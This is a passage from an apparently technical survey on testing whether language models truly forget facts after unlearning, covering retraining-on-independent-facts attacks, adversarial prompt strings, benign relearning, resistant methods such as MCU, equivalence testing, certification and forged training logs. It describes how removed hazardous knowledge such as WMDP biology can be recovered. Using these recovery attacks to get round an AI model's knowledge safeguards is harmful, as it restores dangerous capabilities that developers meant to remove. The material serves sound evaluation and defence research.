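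This is a strict standard, because it covers every trace of the answer. A model fails it if it says 1949 *because* the truth is 1948, or if it has lost the founding year but kept the fact that the WHO turned fifty in 1998. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Nobody can measure the mutual information directly, since that would mean training many models on different versions of history, so Deeb and Roger instead measure accuracy on questions that are impossible to guess. The mutual information must be high if a model does well on these questions, and is probably low if it scores close to chance.

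### Retraining on independent facts

Their test, *retraining on T* (RTT), has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model has learned and that give no information about one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that the video game Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Make the model unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain it on T.
5. Test it on V.

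Unlearning may have given the model a general tendency not to produce answers of this kind. Retraining on T should reverse that tendency, and because the model unlearned V in the same way, the answers to V may come back too. T contains nothing about V, so if the model can give the date for Pac-Man after retraining on Juan Carlos, the date must have been in its weights before retraining.

Deeb and Roger state the developer's goal as a contest with an attacker who has the weights and T:

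$$\min_{U} \; \max_{A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}_V\big(A(U(\theta), T)\big)\big]$$

Here A is an attack that can use the unlearned weights and the facts in T, acc is the accuracy on V after the attack, and 𝔼 is the average over random splits of the facts. The best unlearning method leaves the lowest accuracy after the most effective attack. RTT is only one attack, so a method can do well against it and still fail against a better one.

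Many earlier relearning tests counted the training steps or examples a model needed to regain what it had lost. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline. If a model regains a set of facts in 50 steps, a tester can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that had never learned them would take.

They used four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned the facts |
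|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | A broad set of exam questions, sorted into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, left after strict filtering for similar questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Finetuning before the test |

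Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) served as T and one as V, and the researchers ran each test with two choices of V. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions.

The *recovery rate* compares the unlearned model with the original after both have gone through the same retraining:

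$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This somewhat overstates the recovery because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the rate is 89%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model has 37 of the original's 45 points, or 82%. On Years, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

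For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, where chance is 25%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is not much more than a model with no information about the birthdays would get. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of the birthdays.

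Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to undo. Similarly, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) suggest in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that removing facts that training added shallowly may take only a small change to the weights, while removing a concept spread through the network may take a broader one. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from pretraining.

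Deeb and Roger corrected the birthday result after a reviewer asked about duplicate names. The first version of their paper had reported recovery rates above 88% for all four datasets, but a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods, which reversed the conclusion for those two. Both versions give 31.2% for the control, so that figure may date from before the correction.

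### A test on facts known to be hidden

Deeb and Roger also checked whether RTT can find information that is certainly still in the model. They finetuned only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress some birthdays and still output others.

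Unlearning lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. (With the duplicate names, the figures had been 32% and 92%.) The first half of the layers had not changed since the model scored 98%, so the birthdays were still in the weights. RTT can therefore recover facts that a model hides selectively, but it regained only 48 of the 63 lost percentage points, so it missed some information that was present.

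If retraining fails to recover facts, that does not prove the unlearning method removed them, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on the facts in T might reverse the changes that hid those facts and leave the facts in V hidden.

### Can the test itself teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and finetuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not trained on. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have concluded that it was recovering lost facts, but Phi-1.5 had never learned them.

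The model may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, or learned to spot patterns in how the right and wrong options were written. With ten questions per author, it may also have learned details from one question that helped it answer another about the same author, unless the researchers put all of each author's questions in either the training set or the test set. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest without recovering anything.

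The format of the retraining data also affects how easily a model relearns. Feng and colleagues took one model trained to unlearn hazardous biology using multiple-choice questions and another trained to unlearn it using ordinary documents. They retrained copies of each on retain-set data in both formats. The models tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who retrains with a different format may therefore see little recovery and think the unlearning worked.

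### How much information can a prompt carry?

Some tests leave the weights alone and use software to search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer better when it comes before the question. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues discuss, other researchers fitted a 100-token string on fewer than ten questions. With this string in front, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 WMDP biology questions correctly. It is natural to conclude that the knowledge was still in the weights, but Feng and colleagues argue that the string could have supplied it. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry

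$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Naming one option out of four takes 2 bits, so they estimate the information in the correct answers as

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

By this estimate, there is just enough room in the string for the answers. But 1,430 bits is too high, because it counts 2 bits for every correct answer, including those the model would get by guessing. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question needed to reach an accuracy of a when all four options are equally likely:

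$$R(a) = 2 - H(a) - (1 - a)\log_2 3$$

where H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. For an accuracy of 55%, this is 2 − 0.993 − 0.713, or about 0.29 bits. Raising accuracy from 25% to 55% on 1,300 questions therefore takes only about 380 bits, which would fit in 26 tokens. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The string has almost four times the capacity it needs, so the argument from capacity is stronger than Feng and colleagues make it.

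Capacity is only an upper limit, though. Even with room for 1,300 answers, the search still needs a source for them. The answers to ten questions contain at most 20 bits, and if the questions are independent, none of those bits help with the other 1,290. The search also used the unlearned model, but any answers it found there must have survived unlearning. The original model still had the answers and could have leaked them, but the search used it only in connection with the few chosen questions, so it is hard to see how hundreds of other answers could have come from it.

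If the model has no hidden knowledge, the string is more likely to help through a shortcut. For example, if the longest option were usually right, a string that made the model prefer long options would raise the model's score on the whole test, and that rule takes far fewer than 380 bits. The calculation assumes the answers follow no pattern, which may not be true of WMDP. Deeb and Roger found so many similar questions in it that they made a filtered version.

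To support their argument, Feng and colleagues finetuned a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers. They used seven of the questions to fit a string to this model, then put the string in front of the questions for the original model, from before the finetuning. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They take this as evidence that a string can carry answers from one model to another. They may be right, but the original model already scored well above chance, so the string may have helped it use what it had learned or follow the question format. A better control would fit a string to a model that had overfitted to deliberately wrong answers. If the original model then started to choose those wrong answers, the string must have carried them. The string was probably helping the model use its own knowledge if accuracy rose anyway.

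### Choosing a letter or writing the answer

A tester can score a multiple-choice question in several ways. One is to show the model all four options and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Another is to leave out the options and compare the average log probability per token of each answer's text. For the WHO question, the first method compares the probability of "B" with those of the other letters, and the second compares the probability of "1948" with those of the other years. A tester can also let the model write an answer and check it.

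These choices can reverse a conclusion. With the 100-token string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when Feng and colleagues graded the letter it chose, but only 26.3% when they graded the answer it wrote. After retraining, unlearned models similarly tended to return to the original model's accuracy when graded by letter, but not when graded by answer text, especially after unlearning with NPO.

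In another experiment, the researchers counted how many answers they could get from a model by adding a short enough string. After NPO, the count was slightly lower than before unlearning when the model had to choose among the four letters, and much lower when the right letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. But when the model had to write out the answer, NPO tended to raise the count above the original model's.

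Whether these results conflict depends on what the tester wants to know. Success in one format is enough to show that an association is in the weights. A model that has lost every trace of the answers can't reliably choose the right letters unless the prompt or a shortcut gives them away. Shortcuts are a greater risk with letter choices than with written answers because the model sees all the options. A low score for written answers doesn't cancel the evidence from letter choices, just as someone who can't recall a name may still recognize it in a list. Written answers matter more to a developer who worries about what users can extract.

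Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible (*minimal information injection*) and reflect the ways people will use the model (*downstream task awareness*). They recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add (the "injection budget") and report results in several formats. They also recommend tests of whether a model has memorized a text. A positive result strongly suggests that the information is present, but a negative one is inconclusive.

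### What independence solves

A tester has to limit how much information the training data contains about the tested facts. RTT does this by choosing T carefully instead of keeping it small. The 628 answers in T contain up to 1,256 bits, and the 157 answers in V up to 314, but if the facts are independent, none of the bits in T are about V. An injection budget that counted all the information in T would therefore make RTT look like a poor test.

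The Phi-1.5 experiment shows why independence needs checking. Deeb and Roger checked it with a control that measures how much retraining on T helps a model that never learned the facts, but they ran this control only for the birthdays. They had no version of Llama 3 without the 20th century in its training data, so for the other datasets they relied on sorting and filtering the questions. Those datasets are also the ones where all three methods had recovery rates above 88%.

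Some facts in Years may not be as independent as they look. Juan Carlos became king two days after Francisco Franco died, so a model that has lost the date of the accession but kept the date of Franco's death could work out 1975. By Deeb and Roger's definition, this would be a failure to remove the information, since the answer is still somewhere in the weights. But a correct answer wouldn't show that the association between Juan Carlos and 1975 survived.

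The study's best evidence is therefore the high recovery of birthdays after RMU and in the experiment with frozen layers. Nobody can infer a random birth year from other facts, and the control suggests that new learning during retraining accounts for at most a few percentage points.

RTT also partly addresses the objection about format. The model unlearned plain statements and was then retrained on multiple-choice questions, so a match between the two formats can't explain the recovery. But the tests were all multiple choice, so they don't show whether the model could have written the answers without seeing the options.

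### Comparing relearning speeds

A tester can also use training that teaches the association, as long as a reference model that never learned it gets the same training. If the unlearned model learns the association faster than the reference model, something from its earlier training probably remains. Building a reference model is practical when the models are small.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so any test of outputs would have shown nearly perfect unlearning. But when the researchers finetuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned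 it much faster.

They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the same reference model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. Its outputs were nearly the same as those of the bilingual network trained to imitate the reference model, so the difference in learning speed must come from what was left in the bilingual network's weights. TOFU's forget quality depends only on outputs, so it would not have detected what was left. But this may have been a general ability to process Korean text, so the result is weak evidence about any single fact.

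*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured relearning in 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. After unlearning biology with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the baseline. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million, so the RMU model clearly had a head start.

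Results from finetuning an unlearned model on the forget set are hard to interpret without a reference model. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that almost eliminated leaks on one version of TOFU, as graded by another model, but its scores got worse after this finetuning. The forget set contains the answers, so even a model that had lost them completely would have learned some of them again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the same kind of training and included a model retrained without the forget set. Models unlearned with its new method regained the facts more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still fell short of the retrained model.

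The reference model has to go through the relearning too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied much simpler models that learn triples from a database. Even a model retrained without the forgotten triples learned to predict some of them after further training on data that contained none of them, perhaps because the other triples helped to predict them. A tester who compared the unlearned model's score after this training with the reference model's score before it would have blamed the unlearning method for the whole recovery.

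### Relearning from unrelated text

If a test retrains the model on data that contains nothing about the forgotten facts, it is harder to argue that the test taught them. *BLUR* (2025) retrained unlearned models on texts that did not contain the answers but varied in how closely they related to the forgotten topic. For the Harry Potter books, these included descriptions of the characters, general text about wizards, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler. Texts closer to the topic seemed to bring back more of the forgotten knowledge.

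Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best result during training, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the Latin filler worked about as well as the rest. However, they measured recovery by how closely the answers overlapped with the original model's, and some of that overlap may have come from the model writing normal sentences again.

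They argue that sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and then asked for the authors' names, for example the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The correct answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One retraining set asked about other details of the same authors' lives, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another asked for the names of *different* authors in nearly the same words as the test. To measure how similar the sets were to the test questions, they used

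$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and |s| is the length of a text. "Born in 1948" and "born in 1949" differ in one of 12 characters, so their similarity is 0.92. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity to the test of 0.45, and those about the same authors' lives 0.23.

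Training on questions about other authors consistently recovered more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered no names, even though the questions contained them, while training on questions about other authors recovered names after only a few updates.

This result is good evidence that the test recovered the association rather than teaching it again. The model had to write the author's full name exactly, with no options to choose from, and practice with other authors' names can't teach a model to write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", so the name must have been in the weights. The result also shows that facts learned in finetuning can survive unlearning, although RTT recovered few of Deeb and Roger's birthdays after two of the three methods.

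Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning may also improve unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this, later training brought back much less of the removed information.

Ordinary finetuning can accidentally have the same effect. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearned models scored 0% on the forget set, but most of the models recovered some of the target knowledge after training on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests two possible reasons. Unlearning may change the weights so little that almost any further change can undo it. The forgotten information may also share internal features with things the model still needs, so training on those things restores the shared features.

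### Unlearning methods that resist

Some newer methods hold up much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran RTT on several of them with Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares accuracy on the forgotten questions for RMU and for the best combination that includes their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Guessing would give about 25%.

| Dataset | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after retraining | MCU combination, before retraining | MCU combination, after retraining |
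|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU again lost much of its effect, while scores with the combination stayed close to chance. The combination also did less damage to the model's other abilities. The model's MMLU score fell from 65.1% to no lower than 63.8% with the combination, and to between 45.5% and 56.8% with RMU.

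MCU by itself helped only a little. Adding it to RMU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique called CIR, which filters the changes that unlearning makes to the weights. With a method that disrupts the model's feed-forward layers, accuracy after retraining was 55.8% when the method was used alone, 37.2% with CIR added, and 31.6% with both CIR and MCU.

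Xiao and colleagues explain the resistance by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions, which retraining quickly reverses. MCU moves the changes to the minor ones. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that n steps of retraining reverse is about

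$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n}$$

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσₖ²n is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

If MCU works because its changes take much longer to reverse, its good results are harder to interpret, because RTT would fail to find the facts whether they were gone or still in the weights. Xiao and colleagues also note that they have not tested MCU against jailbreaks. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with a reference model, which gives a better idea of what a good result should look like. When the researchers retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set, their version of NPO stayed close to the reference model throughout. This doesn't prove that the facts were removed either, because Lee and colleagues found that two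 models can behave alike and still have different information in their weights.

The evidence for removal is better when the final weights were never trained directly on the information. Shilov and colleagues reserve part of a network for biology during pretraining and set that part to zero afterwards. The rest of the network gets no updates from text labelled as biology. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for the model trained without biology and the related subjects. However, developers have to decide what to remove before they train the model.

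Lee and colleagues' approach works on a model that already exists. They apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the result. In some cases, the new network relearned the removed ability almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. To save computing power, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

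$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 nothing of the old weights is left. They then train the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. At its strongest setting, this was as resistant to relearning as retraining on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

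A network trained to imitate the unlearned model can still learn whatever shows in that model's outputs. On arithmetic, RMU left some of the unwanted ability visible in the outputs, and the new network relearned it more easily than after other unlearning methods. But a network that learns only from outputs has no obvious way to pick up information that doesn't affect them.

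## Why is it so hard to show that an association is absent?

One successful test can show that a model holds an association. If an unlearned model gives 1948 as the WHO's founding year more often than guessing would explain, and neither the prompt nor the test supplied the year, the association is in its weights, however many other tests the model fails. To show directly that the association is absent, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, every way of reading the activations and every short period of retraining that might recover the year. Nobody can try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens alone.

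Untried tests matter because it is hard to know in advance which test will detect an association. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But a tester can work out how much of an association could remain without the tests detecting it.

### How much a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model for the WHO's founding year in 300 independent trials and never gets 1948. If the model gives that answer with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When no trial gives the answer, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A rate of 0.5%, which 300 failures can't exclude, would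 produce about 5,000 correct answers in a million trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, the tester effectively has only ten trials and the limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled from, while someone who wants the date will look for any prompt that works.

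Multiple-choice tests have the further problem of lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows 5% of the facts and guesses the rest will get 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 28.75% right, compared with 25% for a model that knows none. To tell these apart, a tester might accept a 5% risk of wrongly flagging the model that knows nothing and want an 80% chance of flagging the other one (the test's *power*). If p₀ and p₁ are the two expected scores, the number of questions needed is about

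$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.712 + 0.381}{0.0375}\right)^2 \approx 850$$

The number rises steeply as the share of known facts falls, and drops sharply if guessing is harder:

| Options per question | Facts the model knows | Expected score | Questions needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 32.5% | 220 |
| 4 | 5% | 28.75% | 850 |
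| 4 | 1% | 25.75% | 20,700 |
| 100 | 5% | 5.95% | 70 |

Deeb and Roger tested recovery on sets of 157 questions. That is enough to detect the large recoveries they found, but a test of that size would detect a model that knows 5% of the facts only about 30% of the time. A score near chance on 157 questions is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method removed all the facts.

### Stating a tolerance in advance

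Testers often compare an unlearned model with a reference model and report a p-value, as in forget quality. A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ. A high one may mean that they are alike or that the test had too few questions to detect the difference. For a gap of 0.2, the approximation for forget quality gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.0000002 with 400, so a developer could get a better result by using fewer questions.

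Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that a statistical test can reject the hypothesis that two distributions are the same but can never confirm it. This also limits newer auditing tools. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a Google Research method for finding significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a method can expose failed unlearning, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that unlearning worked.

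An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a tolerance, the largest difference small enough to ignore, then assumes that the real difference is larger unless the data show otherwise. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the unlearned model scores 26% where the reference model scores 25%. If each model answered 850 questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. This is within the tolerance, so the tester can conclude, at the 5% level, that the models are equivalent on this test. With 200 questions each, the interval runs from about −6.2 to 8.2 points, and the tester can't conclude either that the models are equivalent or that they differ.

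The tolerance has to apply in both directions, because a model that scores well below chance must be using some information about the right answers to avoid them. The size of the tolerance also needs a justification. On four-option questions, a tolerance of 5 points would allow the unlearned model to recall almost 7% more of the facts than the reference model does.

*Certified unlearning* sets a tolerance for every test at once. If U is the unlearned model, R is a model produced without the forget set, and S is any set of possible models, then

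$$\Pr[U \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with U and R exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. S could be all the models that pass a certain test. If 5% of reference models would pass it, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 mean that at most 5.5% of unlearned models would. No amount of testing can establish this guarantee. It has to come from a mathematical proof about the unlearning algorithm, and most such proofs rely on assumptions about the training problem that neural networks don't satisfy.

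Testing can disprove the guarantee, though. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) include a random half of some candidate batches in the training data and leave out the other half. They then unlearn the included batches, and an auditor examines the final model to guess which batches it was trained on. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, a formula converts the excess into a lower bound on ε. The procedure needs many runs of training and unlearning.

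In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, two certified methods gave very small bounds. Several uncertified methods, including gradient ascent and finetuning on the retain set, often gave bounds above 50. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee that weak would be worthless. The small bounds are consistent with the certified methods' guarantees but don't prove them, because a better auditor might have guessed more batches correctly.

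### Comparison with a model that never learned the fact

A model that has learned only roughly when the WHO was founded will still sometimes answer 1948. If it gives that answer 5% of the time, the chance that it never appears in 300 trials is about two in ten million. A model that never outputs 1948 after unlearning may therefore have learned to avoid that year, in which case it still contains the information. Comparing it with a reference model would reveal this.

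Ideally, the reference model has the same design and training as the unlearned one, except that its training data omits the texts that state or imply the fact. For a large model, this means repeating all of pretraining, preferably several times, because runs that differ only in their random choices also produce somewhat different models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" for this reason and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

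Developers who filter their pretraining data also produce reference models for testing unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters pretraining data to give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to undo by tampering. Because such a model never trained on the filtered text, a tester can compare it with a similar model that trained on everything and then went through unlearning. Shilov and colleagues later made this kind of comparison by measuring how fast small models trained on Wikipedia relearned biology.

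Filtering works better for a subject such as biology than for a single date. A filter that deletes sentences containing both "World Health Organization" and "1948" would miss a sentence saying that the organization turned fifty in 1998. Deleting every text about the WHO would produce a model that can't place the WHO's founding in the right century. That model would name 1948 less often than one that lacks only the date, so an unlearned model compared with it would seem to have kept more of the association than it did.

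Some researchers try to work without a reference model. In the SVELA task, part of a 2026 evaluation campaign for language technology, entrants receive a model that has unlearned some facts about fictional people and must classify each fact as retained, forgotten or never used in training. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, trained classifiers on statistics of the model's token scores, such as their spread and entropy. The classifiers' macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three classes, was 0.32 to 0.33 for whole identities and 0.28 to 0.29 for single facts.

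This beat the official baseline (0.27 to 0.29), but random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three classes were equally common. The distinction the task requires is especially hard to make from outputs, since a model that has truly forgotten a fact should behave like one that never learned it.

### A document is not a fact

*Membership inference*, a common way to audit unlearning, tests whether a model trained on a particular text, which is a separate question from whether it holds an association. The tester might check, for example, whether the model gives the text a higher probability than similar texts. If the test finds no sign that the model trained on the text after unlearning, developers may conclude that the model has forgotten it, but this result doesn't show that the association is absent.

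Many documents give the founding year of the WHO, so a developer could remove every trace of one of them and leave the association intact. Membership inference is more relevant when a fact appears in only one known set of documents, as with TOFU's invented authors. Even then, a model can train on a document without learning the association in it.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed this with *canaries*, training examples that contain made-up secrets. They finetuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Some examples also contained a customer's name and a random four-digit code, which the model had to repeat in its answer. In one version, the customer's message included the code. In the other, "[redacted]" replaced the code in the message, so the model could produce the code only by learning to link it to the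 rest of the message.

They then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. When the training messages had hidden the code, the true one typically ranked first after 16 appearances. When the messages had shown it, the true code typically ranked no higher than about 4,350th, even after 64 appearances. The model trained on visible codes also copied a new code every time the researchers put one in the message. It had learned to copy codes, but not which code belonged to which customer.

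A failed membership test is also weak evidence about the document itself. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues regard membership inference as generally impossible for the pretraining data of large language models, because the models see trillions of tokens and usually see each text only once. If the test would also have failed before unlearning, its failure afterwards is no evidence that unlearning worked. *SMI* (2026) calls it "illusory forgetting" when testers mistake a failed attack for successful unlearning.

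### Could the same weights have come from other data?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an auditor with full access to the weights cannot show that a document had no influence on them, because training with the document and training without it can lead to the same weights.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the developer's software takes a batch of b examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Let g be the weights after such a step, μ their average over all possible batches, and σ² the variance from a single example. The variance for a batch is then σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

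$$\Pr\left(\lVert g - \mu \rVert \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is a distance between two sets of weights. If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, training on a batch of 1,000 examples gives weights within 0.1 of the average at least 90% of the time, and training on a batch of 10,000 does so at least 99% of the time. Two large batches with no examples in common are therefore likely to change the weights in almost the same way.

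A dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose the developer has kept a log of every batch and of the weights after each step, and someone asks the developer to remove a document. For each batch that contains the document, the developer finds another batch that doesn't contain it and has nearly the same effect on the weights, and records that one in the log instead. An auditor who repeats the steps gets almost exactly the recorded weights. The log now appears to prove that the model never trained on the document, even though the developer hasn't changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

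They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each step they wanted to replace, they generated many random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one that produced weights closest to those recorded. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew the replacements from a sixtieth of the dataset.

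Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm. A developer therefore can't prove unlearning from the weights alone and has to show that a suitable procedure ran.

Later work disputes how easy forging would be in practice. An auditor who repeats a training step on different hardware gets slightly different weights because of rounding. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this noise and found that existing forgeries produce much larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who sets the threshold at the level of the noise would therefore catch these forgeries.

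A forger could try to construct special examples that match more closely. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove for several kinds of model that the examples that would work make up a tiny part of all possible data. Under certain conditions, their share shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where ε is the allowed error in the update, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, reducing the error tenfold makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. A forger isn't limited to random draws and can search for these examples, but Dixit and colleagues expect them to look so unlike ordinary data that an auditor could detect them.

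These results suggest that forging is difficult, because batches of real data leave errors that are too large and specially constructed batches look strange. But both kinds of detection require the training record, so neither makes it possible to certify unlearning from the weights alone. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the call for verifiable procedures with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known forging attacks.

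The argument about forging is about documents, and it is weaker when applied to facts. If the model answers 1948 without help from the prompt, the date is in the weights, whichever log is genuine. Even perfect proof that a developer retrained without one document wouldn't show that the model lacks a fact that other documents contain.

### Traces of deliberate unlearning

A model's weights can show that someone attempted unlearning, even though they can't prove that it succeeded. Mou and colleagues used LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) to make Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer. They then tried to pick out the unlearned question from five candidates without seeing any of the answers. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

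Reading the model's answers hardly helped GPT-4, which picked the right question 22.5% of the time. Methods based on the model's output probabilities did about as poorly. The *gradient*, which measures how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a question, was much more useful. The question with the largest gradient was the right one 35% to 41% of the time. Comparing the gradient in the added weights with the gradient in the original weights identified the right question 99% of the time. In 30 models that had unlearned facts about real people, a two-stage version of this method found the right question among 2,878 possibilities in 90% of cases.

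The 99% figure may not carry over to published models. The comparison requires knowing which weights the developer added, and a developer can merge them into the model's other weights before release. The training was also extreme, with 600 passes over one question. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* similarly reports that comparing a model before and after unlearning can help attackers work out what the developer wanted to remove.

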